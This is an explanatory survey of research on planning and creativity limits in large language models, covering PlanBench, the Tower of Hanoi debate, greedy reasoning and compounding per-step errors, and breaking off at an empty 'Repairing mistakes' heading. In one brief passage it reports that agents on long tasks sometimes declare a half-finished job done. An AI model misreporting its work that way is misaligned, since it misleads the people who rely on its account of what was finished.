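# Long-horizon planning and creativity as capability gaps in large language models

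## What the two gaps are and how language models work

Since 2023, researchers have often named long-horizon planning and creativity as weak points of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Long-horizon planning means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting point to a distant goal, and carrying it out. Creativity roughly means producing work that is both new and good, though researchers disagree about how to test for it. Much of the debate over how capable these systems will become concerns these two abilities, because a model needs planning to run a project by itself and creativity to do original research.

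Several of the early findings no longer hold. Many of them concern GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Since then, developers have changed how they train models and the software they put around them.

### How developers build a model

A large language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable values called weights. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* that "large" refers to the number of weights, which was about 175 billion in GPT-3, a predecessor of GPT-4. Training begins with next-token prediction, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. The model receives some text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A separate program then adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

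To write, the model picks a token, adds it to the text so far, and repeats. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For a response of n tokens, r₁ to rₙ, to a prompt p:

P(r₁, …, rₙ | p) = P(r₁ | p) × P(r₂ | p, r₁) × … × P(rₙ | p, r₁, …, rₙ₋₁)

This procedure doesn't require the model to decide on an ending before it writes the beginning, and much of the doubt about whether models can plan comes from that fact.

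After this stage, a model is good at continuing text but not especially useful, so developers train it further. In preference tuning, people rate outputs, and the training makes outputs like the highly rated ones more likely. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts problems in mathematics or coding, a program rather than a person checks the answers, and the training rewards the attempts that passed. This method needs a program that can check the work, so it is much more useful for some kinds of work than others. A computer can run tests on code in seconds, but nobody has a program that dependably tells a promising research question from a dull one.

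Developers also train reasoning models, which write out long intermediate working before they answer. A riddle in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, illustrates the difference. The riddle describes something that is dark in the morning and ends up ground and then drowned. A model that answered straight away chose a sugar cube, then explained that sugar looks dark once it is in the coffee. A reasoning model checked a pencil, a coffee bean and a candle against the clues and chose the coffee bean. Writing out the working takes computing power every time someone uses the model. According to the report, gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from later-stage training and from computing at the time of use, while earlier gains came mostly from bigger models and more data.

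An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools. It acts, for instance by opening a web page or running a command, receives the result, and acts again. The scaffold, which some researchers call a harness, is the software around the model that supplies its tools, notes and instructions. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on agents and long tasks, reports that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better scaffold. An agent's score therefore measures the model and scaffold together, and either may be at fault when the agent fails.

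### Steps, text and memory

Chen and colleagues distinguish "long-horizon", "long-context" and "long-term memory" by what each is a property of, although people use the terms almost interchangeably.

- Horizon is a property of the task. It is the number of decisions or actions, one after another, that lie between the start and completion.
- Context length is a property of the model: how much text it can take into account at one time. That amount is its context window.
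- Memory is a property of the whole system. A system has it if information from one step or session remains available at a later one, whether in the window, in an outside store or in the weights.

A system can have a large context window, long-term memory or the ability to complete long tasks without having the other two. A scaffold can take an agent through a very long task with a modest window by repeatedly summarising what has happened and discarding the detail, though it may discard something the agent needs later. A model with an enormous window may still start every session with no memory of earlier ones. A chatbot that stores its user's tastes in food has long-term memory, even if it only uses them to suggest dinner. A bigger window therefore doesn't by itself show that a model is better at planning.

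In a 2023 interview on Microsoft Research's podcast *AI Frontiers*, the computer scientist Sébastien Bubeck said that GPT-4 had passed mock interviews for software engineering jobs at several large companies, and that it had outscored every human user of the practice site on the Amazon one. He thought it misleading to conclude that Amazon could hire GPT-4 as an engineer. Interviewers assume that a human candidate will remember tomorrow what they did today. GPT-4 began each session with no memory of the previous one, and a test made of short tasks could not have revealed this.

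A task's horizon is the number of steps it has, while a model's *time horizon* measures the model's ability. It is the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, at which researchers predict the model will succeed at a stated rate, usually half the time.

### Where the pairing comes from

People often discuss planning and creativity together in large part because of "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", which Bubeck and his colleagues at Microsoft Research published in March 2023. The paper evaluated an early version of GPT-4 that they had used while OpenAI was still developing it, and they were largely impressed. Bubeck had asked the model to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for making diagrams in mathematical documents, because he thought nobody would have put such a drawing online. It produced an abstract but recognisable unicorn. The team thought GPT-4 showed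 some invention, but they discussed its planning failures alongside its trouble with what they called "discontinuous" tasks, which require a leap of insight because steady progress does not lead to the answer.

One of their tests shows why the two gaps seemed related. Cal Newport describes it in *ChatGPT Can't Plan. This Matters*, drawing on a talk Bubeck gave at MIT. The team gave GPT-4 the equation 7 × 4 + 8 × 8 = 92 and told it to change one number on the left to make the total 106. The total has to rise by 14, which is two sevens, so the 4 must become a 6. GPT-4 confidently gave a wrong answer.

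A person can solve this puzzle through small-scale planning, by trying a change, working out the new total and trying another, or can see the answer at once. In his New Yorker essay *Can an A.I. Make Plans?*, Newport quotes Bubeck's description of how he looks at the left side, notices a seven and has "kind of a eureka moment". GPT-4 did neither, and on the podcast Bubeck described a similar puzzle in which the model picked a digit more or less at random. Once the wrong answer was part of the text it was processing, the model kept producing justifications for it.

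In *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) later turned this loose association into a definition. They say a task needs a creative leap of thought if the writer must make several random choices that fit together before producing any output. Their example is the joke "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." The punchline comes last, but the joke works only if "shoes" and "spies" already set it up. On this view, one kind of creativity is planning in a setting where many answers would do and a repeated answer is worth little. They leave aside work that changes the rules of a field, which the philosopher Margaret Boden called transformative creativity.

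Reasoning models can now solve the arithmetic puzzle by trying each number in their working and computing the totals before they commit to an answer. Bubeck said GPT-4 could not follow this procedure. He suspected that next-word prediction might be fine for training, but that the problem lay in generation, where planning and correcting mistakes would require "a slightly different system". Reasoning models still write one token at a time, but they write much more before answering, and developers train them so that the extra writing helps.

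Bubeck also said that GPT-4 was not discovering new knowledge, and suggested that proving a theorem no human knew how to prove would be a clear test of that ability. By late 2025 he had moved to OpenAI, and *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) reported four new mathematical results that human mathematicians had obtained with GPT-5's help. In a 2026 interview, summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI*, he said that in two years models had gone from simulating minutes of a student's thinking to simulating days, or even a week. He was talking about his employer's products, but the proofs that followed later in 2026 are hard to reconcile with a much lower estimate.

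### Three things "gap" can mean

Someone who calls planning or creativity a capability gap may mean that models score below skilled people, that they succeed but not reliably, or that models of this kind cannot do it at all, however large they get. People frequently switch between these claims, even though evidence for one often doesn't support another.

WebArena tests how well agents carry out tasks on websites. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reports a success rate of 61.7% for an agent with a specialised scaffold, against about 78% for people. The figure is old by now, but it clearly shows an agent scoring below people. It doesn't show whether the agent was unreliable, because an agent that always solves the same 61.7% of the tasks and no others would get the same score as one that solves any given task about six times in ten. Users of the first agent need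 to know which tasks to keep away from it, whereas the second agent's work has to be checked. The shortfall doesn't suggest a permanent limit either, since agents had managed only about 14% roughly eighteen months earlier.

In mathematics, language models can solve open problems, but not reliably. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a large batch of results from an internal model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count 372 results from about 4,000 open problems, or 9%, and 63% of those results solve the problem in full. A mathematician who gives this model an open problem should therefore expect no result. This low rate does not show that the model falls short of skilled people, because they had not solved these problems either. The 9% also pools thousands of problems of unequal difficulty, so it does not show how often a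 second attempt at the same problem would succeed. A single correct new proof is enough to refute the claim that models are in principle unable to find one.

Claims that language models are unable to do something in principle need a different kind of support. In 2024, Newport listed GPT-4's failures on the arithmetic puzzle, on block stacking and on the Towers of Hanoi, a game of moving discs between pegs. He concluded that language models could never perform true planning, "no matter how big we push these systems", because their architecture is static and runs in only one direction. The failures were real, but they came from one model answering in one way. The argument about architecture also overlooked a loop, as a reader pointed out in a comment on the post. Every token a model writes goes back into its input, so a model can write a plan and then follow it.

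Even complete failure in a controlled experiment may not show that a model is incapable of the task. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, gave small models a map with several paths leading out from a central point, and trained them to write down the one path that ended at a given goal. The models fitted as many as 200,000 training examples perfectly, but on new maps of the same shape they did no better than chance, choosing the right path about one time in d when there were d paths. When the researchers instead trained models to write the same path backwards, from the goal to the centre, accuracy rose so sharply that even models with no earlier training could solve the task. The architecture was therefore capable of solving the task, but training on the forward order had failed to teach it.

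Bachmann and Nagarajan also give the general reason why arguments from next-token prediction alone prove less than they seem to. The product formula given earlier is an identity of probability theory, so it holds for any distribution over token sequences, including the distribution of texts that an excellent planner would write. A next-token predictor with enough capacity could therefore reproduce those texts. The identity does not show whether training will ever find such a predictor.

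### What the strongest models can do in December 2026

The strongest models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have settled mathematical questions that had been open for decades. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) followed in August. In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* had still listed independent multi-day projects and problems that need novel insight among the things most experts agreed AI could not do.

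Performance remains weaker and harder to measure when success depends on judgment or becomes clear only much later. Long tasks still go wrong in ways that a short test would miss. In July 2026, Chen and colleagues described agents that lose track of an earlier decision, drift from the goal, or declare a half-finished job done.

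## Finding a valid plan when the rules are known

Planning is easiest to test when the tester has written down every rule in advance, because a program can then check whether a model's plan works. In this setting, which computer scientists call classical planning, nothing is hidden and nothing happens by chance, which is rarely true of real projects.

### What counts as a valid plan

Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022), in *PlanBench*, describe a classical planning problem as a domain, an initial state and a goal. The domain lists the facts that can be true or false and the actions that can change them. A state fixes which facts are true. An action has preconditions, which must be true before anyone can take it, and effects, which make some facts true and others false. If s is the set of facts that are true now, taking action a produces the state

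s′ = (s − del(a)) ∪ add(a)

where del(a) contains the facts that a makes false and add(a) the facts that it makes true.

A plan is a list of actions. The checker in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) parses each action, checks that its preconditions hold in the current state, and checks that the goal holds at the end. A plan is valid only if it passes all three checks, and optimal if no valid plan has a lower cost. Checking a plan takes one pass through the list, but finding one can take far longer because a solver choosing among b actions at each of L steps faces b^L possible lists.

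The usual test domain is Blocksworld, which has a table, some blocks and a hand that holds one block at a time. The hand can pick a block up from the table, put it down, unstack it from another block or stack it on another block. It can only take a clear block, meaning one with nothing on top of it, and can only stack onto a clear block.

Suppose that C sits on A, while A and B stand on the table. The goal is to have A on B and B on C. This plan works:

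| Step | Action | Preconditions that hold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack C from A | C is on A and clear, hand is empty | Hand holds C, A is clear |
| 2 | Put down C | Hand holds C | All three blocks are on the table and clear |
| 3 | Pick up B | B is on the table and clear, hand is empty | Hand holds B |
| 4 | Stack B on C | Hand holds B, C is clear | B is on C |
| 5 | Pick up A | A is on the table and clear, hand is empty | Hand holds A |
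| 6 | Stack A on B | Hand holds A, B is clear | A is on B, and the goal holds |

Every block has to move at least once and each move takes two actions, so no shorter plan exists.

The difficulty is the order of the moves. It is better to start by moving C to the table, even though this satisfies neither half of the goal. B and C are both clear at the start, so a solver could instead stack B on C immediately and satisfy half of the goal in two actions, but this leaves A at the bottom of a three-block tower, which the solver then has to dismantle.

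### PlanBench and the renamed blocks

Valmeekam and colleagues built PlanBench to test language models on problems like this. Their software generated 600 Blocksworld problems, translated them into English, and validated the answers. The model received the rules, one solved example, and a new problem. In other tasks it had to find an optimal plan, check a plan, or repair one after an unexpected event. A second domain, Logistics, involved moving packages by truck and plane.

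GPT-4 solved 206 of the 600 Blocksworld problems, or 34.3%, and an older OpenAI model solved 6.8%. When GPT-4 only had to predict the state that a given list of actions would produce, it was right 31.8% of the time. Poor search alone can't explain GPT-4's low planning score, because the model often couldn't keep track of where the blocks were even when the task required no search.

The team also made a version called Mystery Blocksworld, in which misleading words replace the ordinary names. The problems are otherwise identical, and ordinary planning software solves them just as easily. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) later reported that GPT-4 solved 26 of 600 problems with a solved example in the prompt and one of 600 without. Even when the prompt explained how to translate the misleading words back into the ordinary ones, GPT-4 solved only 10%.

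The researchers took this as evidence that GPT-4 was recalling plans that resembled the problem rather than working out new ones. A person would probably also find the renamed puzzle harder, so a drop alone doesn't prove this. But a fall from a third to almost nothing, even with the translation available, is hard to explain if GPT-4 was reasoning from the rules.

### Later scores

OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, and Valmeekam and colleagues tested it within about a week. It solved 97.8% of the ordinary Blocksworld problems; no earlier model had exceeded 62.6%. It also solved 52.8% of the Mystery Blocksworld problems, on which no earlier model had reached 5%. The Mystery vocabulary might have leaked into the training data, so the team replaced the names with random strings, and o1-preview still solved 37.3%.

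o1-preview did much worse on longer problems, solving 23.6% of 110 problems that had 6 to 20 blocks and needed at least 20 steps. Another 100 problems were made impossible by adding a condition that no plan could satisfy. The model correctly called 27 of these unsolvable, but gave a complete, necessarily wrong plan for 54. Fast Downward, a classical planner, solved all 600 of the standard problems on a personal computer in about a quarter of a second each. o1-preview took 40 seconds on average to answer an ordinary Blocksworld problem, at a cost of about 42 cents.

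PlanBench's standard set left little room for improvement after that. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, therefore generated 360 new problems across eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, a contest for planning software. Their Blocksworld problems had up to 477 blocks, and some plans ran to more than 1,000 steps. The models worked without tools, and a validator checked every plan. A later revision of the paper added Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model from 2026.

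| Solver | Solved with ordinary names (of 360) | Solved with random names (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (classical planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro outperformed Scorpion Maidu, a very strong planner that won one of the tracks at the 2023 competition, overall but not in every domain. It solved 44 of 45 Childsnack problems to Scorpion Maidu's 23, but 16 Rovers problems to Scorpion Maidu's 31. The planners had only 30 minutes and a single processor core per problem, whereas the models ran on clusters of specialised chips. The comparison counted any valid plan, but Corrêa and colleagues say classical planners still have a decisive advantage at finding the shortest one.

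### Retrieval, search and outside checkers

The best-known explanation of the early failures comes from Subbarao Kambhampati, who leads the group behind PlanBench. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argued that language models perform approximate retrieval, producing something close to plans in their training data rather than searching for a plan that fits the problem. Several claims support this argument, and later results have not affected them all in the same way.

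One claim is that a model spends the same amount of time on each token however hard the question is, while a real search takes longer on harder problems. That is true of a single token, but a model can write more tokens when a problem is harder. Kambhampati and colleagues anticipated this reply and answered that prompting a model to work step by step changes the problem it receives. Their answer was somewhat persuasive when users had to supply the procedure, but reasoning models write their working without such help. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote substantially more of it when Corrêa and colleagues scrambled the names. Kambhampati's group soon changed its own description, and in *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) it called o1 an "approximate reasoner", in contrast to the approximate retrievers that came before it.

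Replacing the familiar words in a planning problem with random names tests whether a model retrieves plans by their wording. If it does, its performance should collapse, as GPT-4's did. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 14 of its 245 problems. Its written reasoning shows that it often recognised the renamed domains from their structure, including Blocksworld and Sokoban, so it could still have retrieved plans for those. But it never identified Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner, and it lost seven problems in total across those four domains. This model therefore does not seem to retrieve plans by their wording.

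A model may still retrieve a known method. In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often puts every block on the table and then builds the goal towers from the bottom up. This method always works and needs very little search. Applying it to a new problem produces a valid plan, which counts as success on this test but is weaker evidence of how the model would do where no such method exists. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle in which one bad push can make the problem unsolvable, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 of 45 problems and Scorpion Maidu solved 22.

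Kambhampati and colleagues also argued that models can't check their own plans, so asking them to criticise and revise their work shouldn't help. Their evidence came from graph colouring, which means colouring points so that no two connected points match. GPT-4 was no better at verifying colourings than at producing them, and self-criticism made its results worse because it sometimes failed to recognise a correct colouring and ended up with a wrong one. The later planning scores don't test this claim directly, because an outside program checked the plans. o1-preview's plans for impossible problems suggest that the weakness persisted into 2024. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the 360 problems, and a user without a checker would struggle to tell which.

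Kambhampati and colleagues proposed LLM-Modulo, a system in which a language model suggests a plan, outside checkers look for errors, and the model tries again with their criticisms in its prompt. The checkers guarantee that any plan the system returns is valid, but the system finds a valid plan only if the model eventually suggests one. With ordinary language models, this approach reached 82% on a subset of PlanBench's Blocksworld problems and 70% in Logistics.

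The proposal has held up better than the argument about retrieval. A stronger model makes the loop faster, but the checker is still needed to guarantee that the plan is valid. Kambhampati and colleagues also suggested training models on the plans that passed, which is close to the idea behind reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The main drawback is that somebody has to write the checker. This is easy for Blocksworld, but nobody can write a complete checker for a wedding, their example of a plan that can look finished because nobody has tried to execute it.

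### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models fail completely once a puzzle becomes large enough. They tested models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on Blocksworld, the Tower of Hanoi, a river-crossing puzzle and a checker-swapping puzzle.

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and n discs of different sizes, stacked on one peg with the largest at the bottom. The solver must move the stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without ever placing a larger disc on a smaller one. Before the largest disc can move, the other n − 1 discs must be on the spare peg, and afterwards they must move again to sit on top of it. So the minimum number of moves T(n) satisfies

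T(n) = 2T(n − 1) + 1, which gives T(n) = 2ⁿ − 1.

Three discs take 7 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023.

On small puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles. Both kinds scored zero on large puzzles, and in the Tower of Hanoi the reasoning models' accuracy began to fall sharply at about seven or eight discs. As they approached that point, they wrote out less of their reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt made no real difference.

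Critics found a serious mistake in the river-crossing test. In this puzzle, pairs of actors and agents must cross a river, and an actor may not be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that with a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs. The Apple team had marked models wrong for not solving these cases. It dropped them in a revision but stood by the rest, because most of its models had already failed at three pairs, which need only 11 moves. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, got much better results when they gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable versions. It reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of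 moves work, so the size of the puzzle was a poor guide to its difficulty.

Lawsen also argued that the Hanoi failures reflected limits on output length. A move takes about ten tokens, so a 64,000-token answer has room for the solution to a puzzle with up to about 12 discs. Lawsen acknowledged that this can't explain a collapse at eight discs, and suggested that the models were stopping before they reached the limit. One output gave "to avoid making this too long" as the reason for stopping. But stopping early would leave a short list of correct moves, and Shojaee and colleagues found incorrect ones. With eight discs, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255.

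Two further experiments also suggest that token limits were not the main problem. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached, and it still failed consistently from about eight discs. In the Tower of Hanoi retest in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), no answer reached the token limit.

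In a more telling experiment, Lawsen asked models for a program that prints the solution to a 15-disc puzzle. Several did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, although there were few trials. This shows that they had a correct method and that their trouble was in carrying it out without a program. It doesn't show that they could have invented the method, since it appears in textbooks.

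The Apple finding therefore holds only as a result about execution. In mid-2025, leading reasoning models made errors in long lists of simple moves, even when they had space left to write and had been given the algorithm. This doesn't establish a fixed limit. In tests by Corrêa and colleagues, GPT-5 wrote a valid 1,729-step plan in Miconic, a domain about lifts, and a system that split the work into single moves has since completed a Hanoi puzzle of more than a million moves.

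### Is step-by-step reasoning greedy?

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* that models plan badly because step-by-step reasoning acts as a greedy policy. At each step, the model scores the available actions by how good they look now and takes the best one.

The three-block problem shows how this goes wrong. Suppose a solver scores each move by how many parts of the goal it achieves. Moving B onto C scores one and moving C to the table scores zero, so the greedy solver moves B. All three blocks now stand in one tower, and the only legal move is to take B off again.

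In Blocksworld the solver can go back. Wang and colleagues prove that when a greedy solver can't, its loss has no upper limit. If action X scores 2 and leads to a dead end worth nothing, while action Y scores 1 and leads to a reward of 100, the greedy solver takes X and gets nothing. It would do the same if the reward were a million. Beam search, which keeps several candidate plans at once, can also fail, because a solver that keeps the five highest-scoring plans will drop Y if five dead ends score higher. Looking one step past each action before choosing would reveal the reward in this example.

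Their experiment had Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, answer questions by following links through a database of facts. Greedy selection and beam search often chose a first link that scored well but didn't help reach the answer, and lookahead made this mistake much less often. The first choice explained the difference between the methods in this setting, because they all performed equally well when the researchers forced a good first step and all failed when the researchers forced a bad one.

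The argument depends on whether the description fits reasoning models in general. The proof allows the scores to contain no information about what happens later. If a score exactly predicted the total future reward, taking the highest-scoring action would be the best possible policy. Reinforcement learning moves models partway toward this, because it rewards whole attempts and so makes the early steps of successful attempts more likely. Wang and colleagues accept that this kind of training builds long-range decisions into the weights, but object that it doesn't let the model revise an early decision during the task.

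However, a reasoning model can revise its plan while it is still writing its working and hasn't acted. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results on classical planning are hard to reconcile with the claim that such models can only plan greedily. That claim is more plausible for agents that think briefly and then take actions they can't undo, such as buying a ticket. Wang and colleagues propose FLARE for these agents. It simulates several possible futures, commits to one action, and then plans again. The small Llama model with FLARE frequently beat GPT-4o, which used ordinary step-by-step reasoning. This is good evidence that lookahead helps weaker models, but it doesn't show how much the strongest ones would gain.

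### When the agent has to find the facts

In all the puzzles above, the prompt contains everything the solver needs, but someone planning a trip has to look up the trains first. *DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of planning with 120 travel tasks and 120 shopping tasks. An agent searches databases of transport, hotels or products, then writes a minute-by-minute itinerary or fills a shopping basket. The rules are still fixed and a program still checks the result, but the agent has to discover many of the constraints, such as a museum being closed on the chosen day. Some shopping tasks contain the same kind of trap as the three blocks puzzle. A coupon can make a more expensive item part of the cheapest basket, so picking the cheapest version of each item gives the wrong answer.

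In January 2026 the best model, GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort, filled the basket correctly in 54.2% of the shopping tasks and produced a fully correct itinerary in 35.0% of the travel tasks. Even so, its itineraries passed an average of 88.5% of the eight groups of common-sense checks, and 83.3% of the itineraries met every request from the user.

Multiplying the pass rates accounts for much of the gap between the partial scores and the final one. If each of the eight groups failed independently at the average rate, and the user's requests also failed independently, about 31% of itineraries (0.885⁸ × 0.833) would pass everything, slightly below the actual figure. Zhang and colleagues read the gap as a failure to combine correct pieces into a coherent whole. The stronger evidence for this comes from 140 failed attempts by Claude Opus 4.5 that they examined by hand. The most common errors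 involved the plan as a whole, such as overlapping activities or a poor combination of coupons. The model also missed unstated constraints, for instance by booking a flight for four people when only two seats were left.

*PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which comes from a different group than PlanBench, makes the tools hard to find. It gives agents 327 retail questions and a library of 1,665 tools, but an agent sees only the tools its searches return. Each tool turns some pieces of information into others, for example a product and a shop into a stock level. The shortest solution to each question takes five to nine tool calls. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 77.1% of the questions and GPT-5.4 answered 51.9%.

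Length alone can't explain the failures, because five to nine calls is far fewer than the hundreds of steps that Gemini 3.1 Pro managed in classical planning. The direction of search seems to matter. An agent can search forwards for tools that use what it already knows, or backwards for tools that produce what it needs. Models that searched backwards relatively more often were also more accurate, with a correlation of 0.80, but there were only ten models, and the stronger ones may simply be better at both.

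Liu and colleagues then broke some of the tools, always leaving at least one route to the answer. GPT-5.4's score fell to about 30% when one route remained, and to 11.4% when that route was the longest. Silent failures hurt performance the most, because the agent got no error message to signal that it should try something else. For example, a tool might return "tuna" as the status of a refund, and agents sometimes passed such values on to the next tool.

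With every tool working, agents seldom failed from the start. In 72.4% of GPT-5.4's failures, the agent made some progress, took a step that led nowhere, and never made progress again. In the failed runs the team analysed, the agent had already found a helpful tool before 78% of the unproductive calls, but it tended to use whatever it had found most recently. When the team reduced the number of working routes and told agents to keep exploring each time they were about to give a wrong answer, most models gained less than five percentage points.

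## How small errors add up over many steps

A model that rarely makes a mistake on a single step can still fail at most long tasks, because each step is another chance to go wrong. At a New York University debate in March 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used this observation to argue that language models are a dead end. He was still making the argument in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

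### LeCun's argument

LeCun (2024) wrote on a slide for a talk at Harvard that "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed," referring to models that write one token at a time. He gave his reasoning in a thread that the Japanese web page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* reproduces. The correct answers to a question form a tree, which branches wherever more than one next token would be correct. If e is the probability that any new token leaves the tree, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as n grows.

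The same reasoning applies to any task made of steps, such as the moves in a puzzle or the commands an agent types. If p is the step accuracy, so that p = 1 − e, then

P(all n steps correct) = p × p × … × p = pⁿ

The argument rests on three premises:

- Each step succeeds with the same probability p.
- The steps are independent, so a mistake on one step doesn't make a mistake on another more or less likely.
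- Nothing repairs a mistake, so a single wrong step ruins the whole task.

LeCun accepted that training can reduce e, but said it can't eliminate the problem, and that a solution would need models that are just as fluent without being autoregressive. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, notes that LeCun called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but asks whether the premises describe the systems people run, many of which include a program that checks the model's work.

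### How far a model gets

The formula also gives the number of steps H that a model can complete at a chosen success rate s. Setting p^H = s and taking logarithms of both sides gives H × ln(p) = ln(s), so

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Step accuracy | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 90% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 105 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 1,054 |

These numbers support LeCun's pessimism, since a model that gets 99.9% of steps right will fail half the time on a task of 693 steps. It will succeed nine times out of ten only on tasks about 15% as long.

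Small gains in per-step accuracy can greatly extend the tasks a model can complete. When errors are rare, the task length H at which a model succeeds half the time is roughly 0.69/e, where e is the error rate per step. Cutting the error rate by a factor of ten therefore makes the achievable task ten times longer. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% accuracy would have this effect, yet it would barely register on a test of single steps.

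*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this to argue that short tests can make progress look slower than it is. Raising H from 1 step to 2, 4, 8, 16 and then 32 requires step accuracy to rise from 50% to about 71%, 84%, 92%, 96% and then 98%. Each gain in accuracy is smaller than the last, but each one doubles H. The half-life model applies the same kind of curve to tasks measured in human working time instead of steps.

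The formula can also rule out some values of p. GPT-5 produced a valid plan of 1,729 steps in the Miconic lift domain. If each step had succeeded independently 99% of the time, the probability of a valid plan that long would have been about 3 in 100 million. Either GPT-5's step accuracy was much higher than 99%, or it corrected mistakes in its working before giving the plan.

### When the model already has the plan

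A model can fail at a long task because it chose a bad plan or because it carried out a good one badly. Sinha and colleagues designed a test that allowed only the second kind of failure. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned common five-letter words whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. If "apple" stood for 12 and "chair" for −5, the total would be 12 after "apple" and 7 after "chair". The list of words was the plan, and the dictionary contained all the necessary knowledge.

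The researchers first tested models from two families, Qwen3 and Gemma3, with between 4 billion and 32 billion weights, and told them to answer without writing out their reasoning. All except the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. With a constant accuracy of 99% per step, its chance would have stayed above 50% until about turn 69. Larger models lasted considerably longer than smaller ones, even though they all had the same plan and facts.

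Step accuracy fell as the task went on, so the premise of a constant p was wrong. The growing length of the text or the mistakes in it could have caused the decline. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of the earlier turns. When they made every earlier answer correct, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, so length caused part of the decline. When they inserted wrong answers, accuracy at turn 100 fell further, and it fell more as they inserted more. They call this effect of earlier mistakes self-conditioning. They suggest that it comes from training models to produce the most likely continuation of a text, since a text full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong sum.

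Very large models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the record contained no errors, but they did worse when it contained some. One mistake in these models therefore raises the chance of the next, so errors add up faster than LeCun's formula implies, because the formula assumes that errors are independent.

Reasoning models did not have this problem. The Qwen3 reasoning models' accuracy at turn 100 was stable even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. This may be because reinforcement learning rewards correct answers, which weakens the tendency to continue a pattern. Another possible explanation is that these models start each turn afresh because they no longer have access to their working from earlier turns. Removing earlier turns from the prompt helped the non-reasoning models, while telling them to check their answers only partly solved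 the problem.

Reasoning also let models carry out many more steps in a single answer. The team gave each model a list of words all at once and found the longest list it could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, managed at most six words. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If the formula held, GPT-5's result would mean about one uncorrected error in 10,000 steps, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's about one in 540.

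These results support reading "The Illusion of Thinking" as a finding about execution, since models given the entire plan still failed when the list of steps was long enough. They are less informative about agents doing real tasks, which usually allow many possible actions and more than one acceptable plan, whereas this test has one right total. A model can also add the numbers in any order, so the steps in a single long list don't each depend on the one before. Sinha and colleagues describe success on their test as necessary but not sufficient for real long tasks, though they also found self-conditioning in more realistic agent tests, including one involving online shopping.

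### Repairing mistakes

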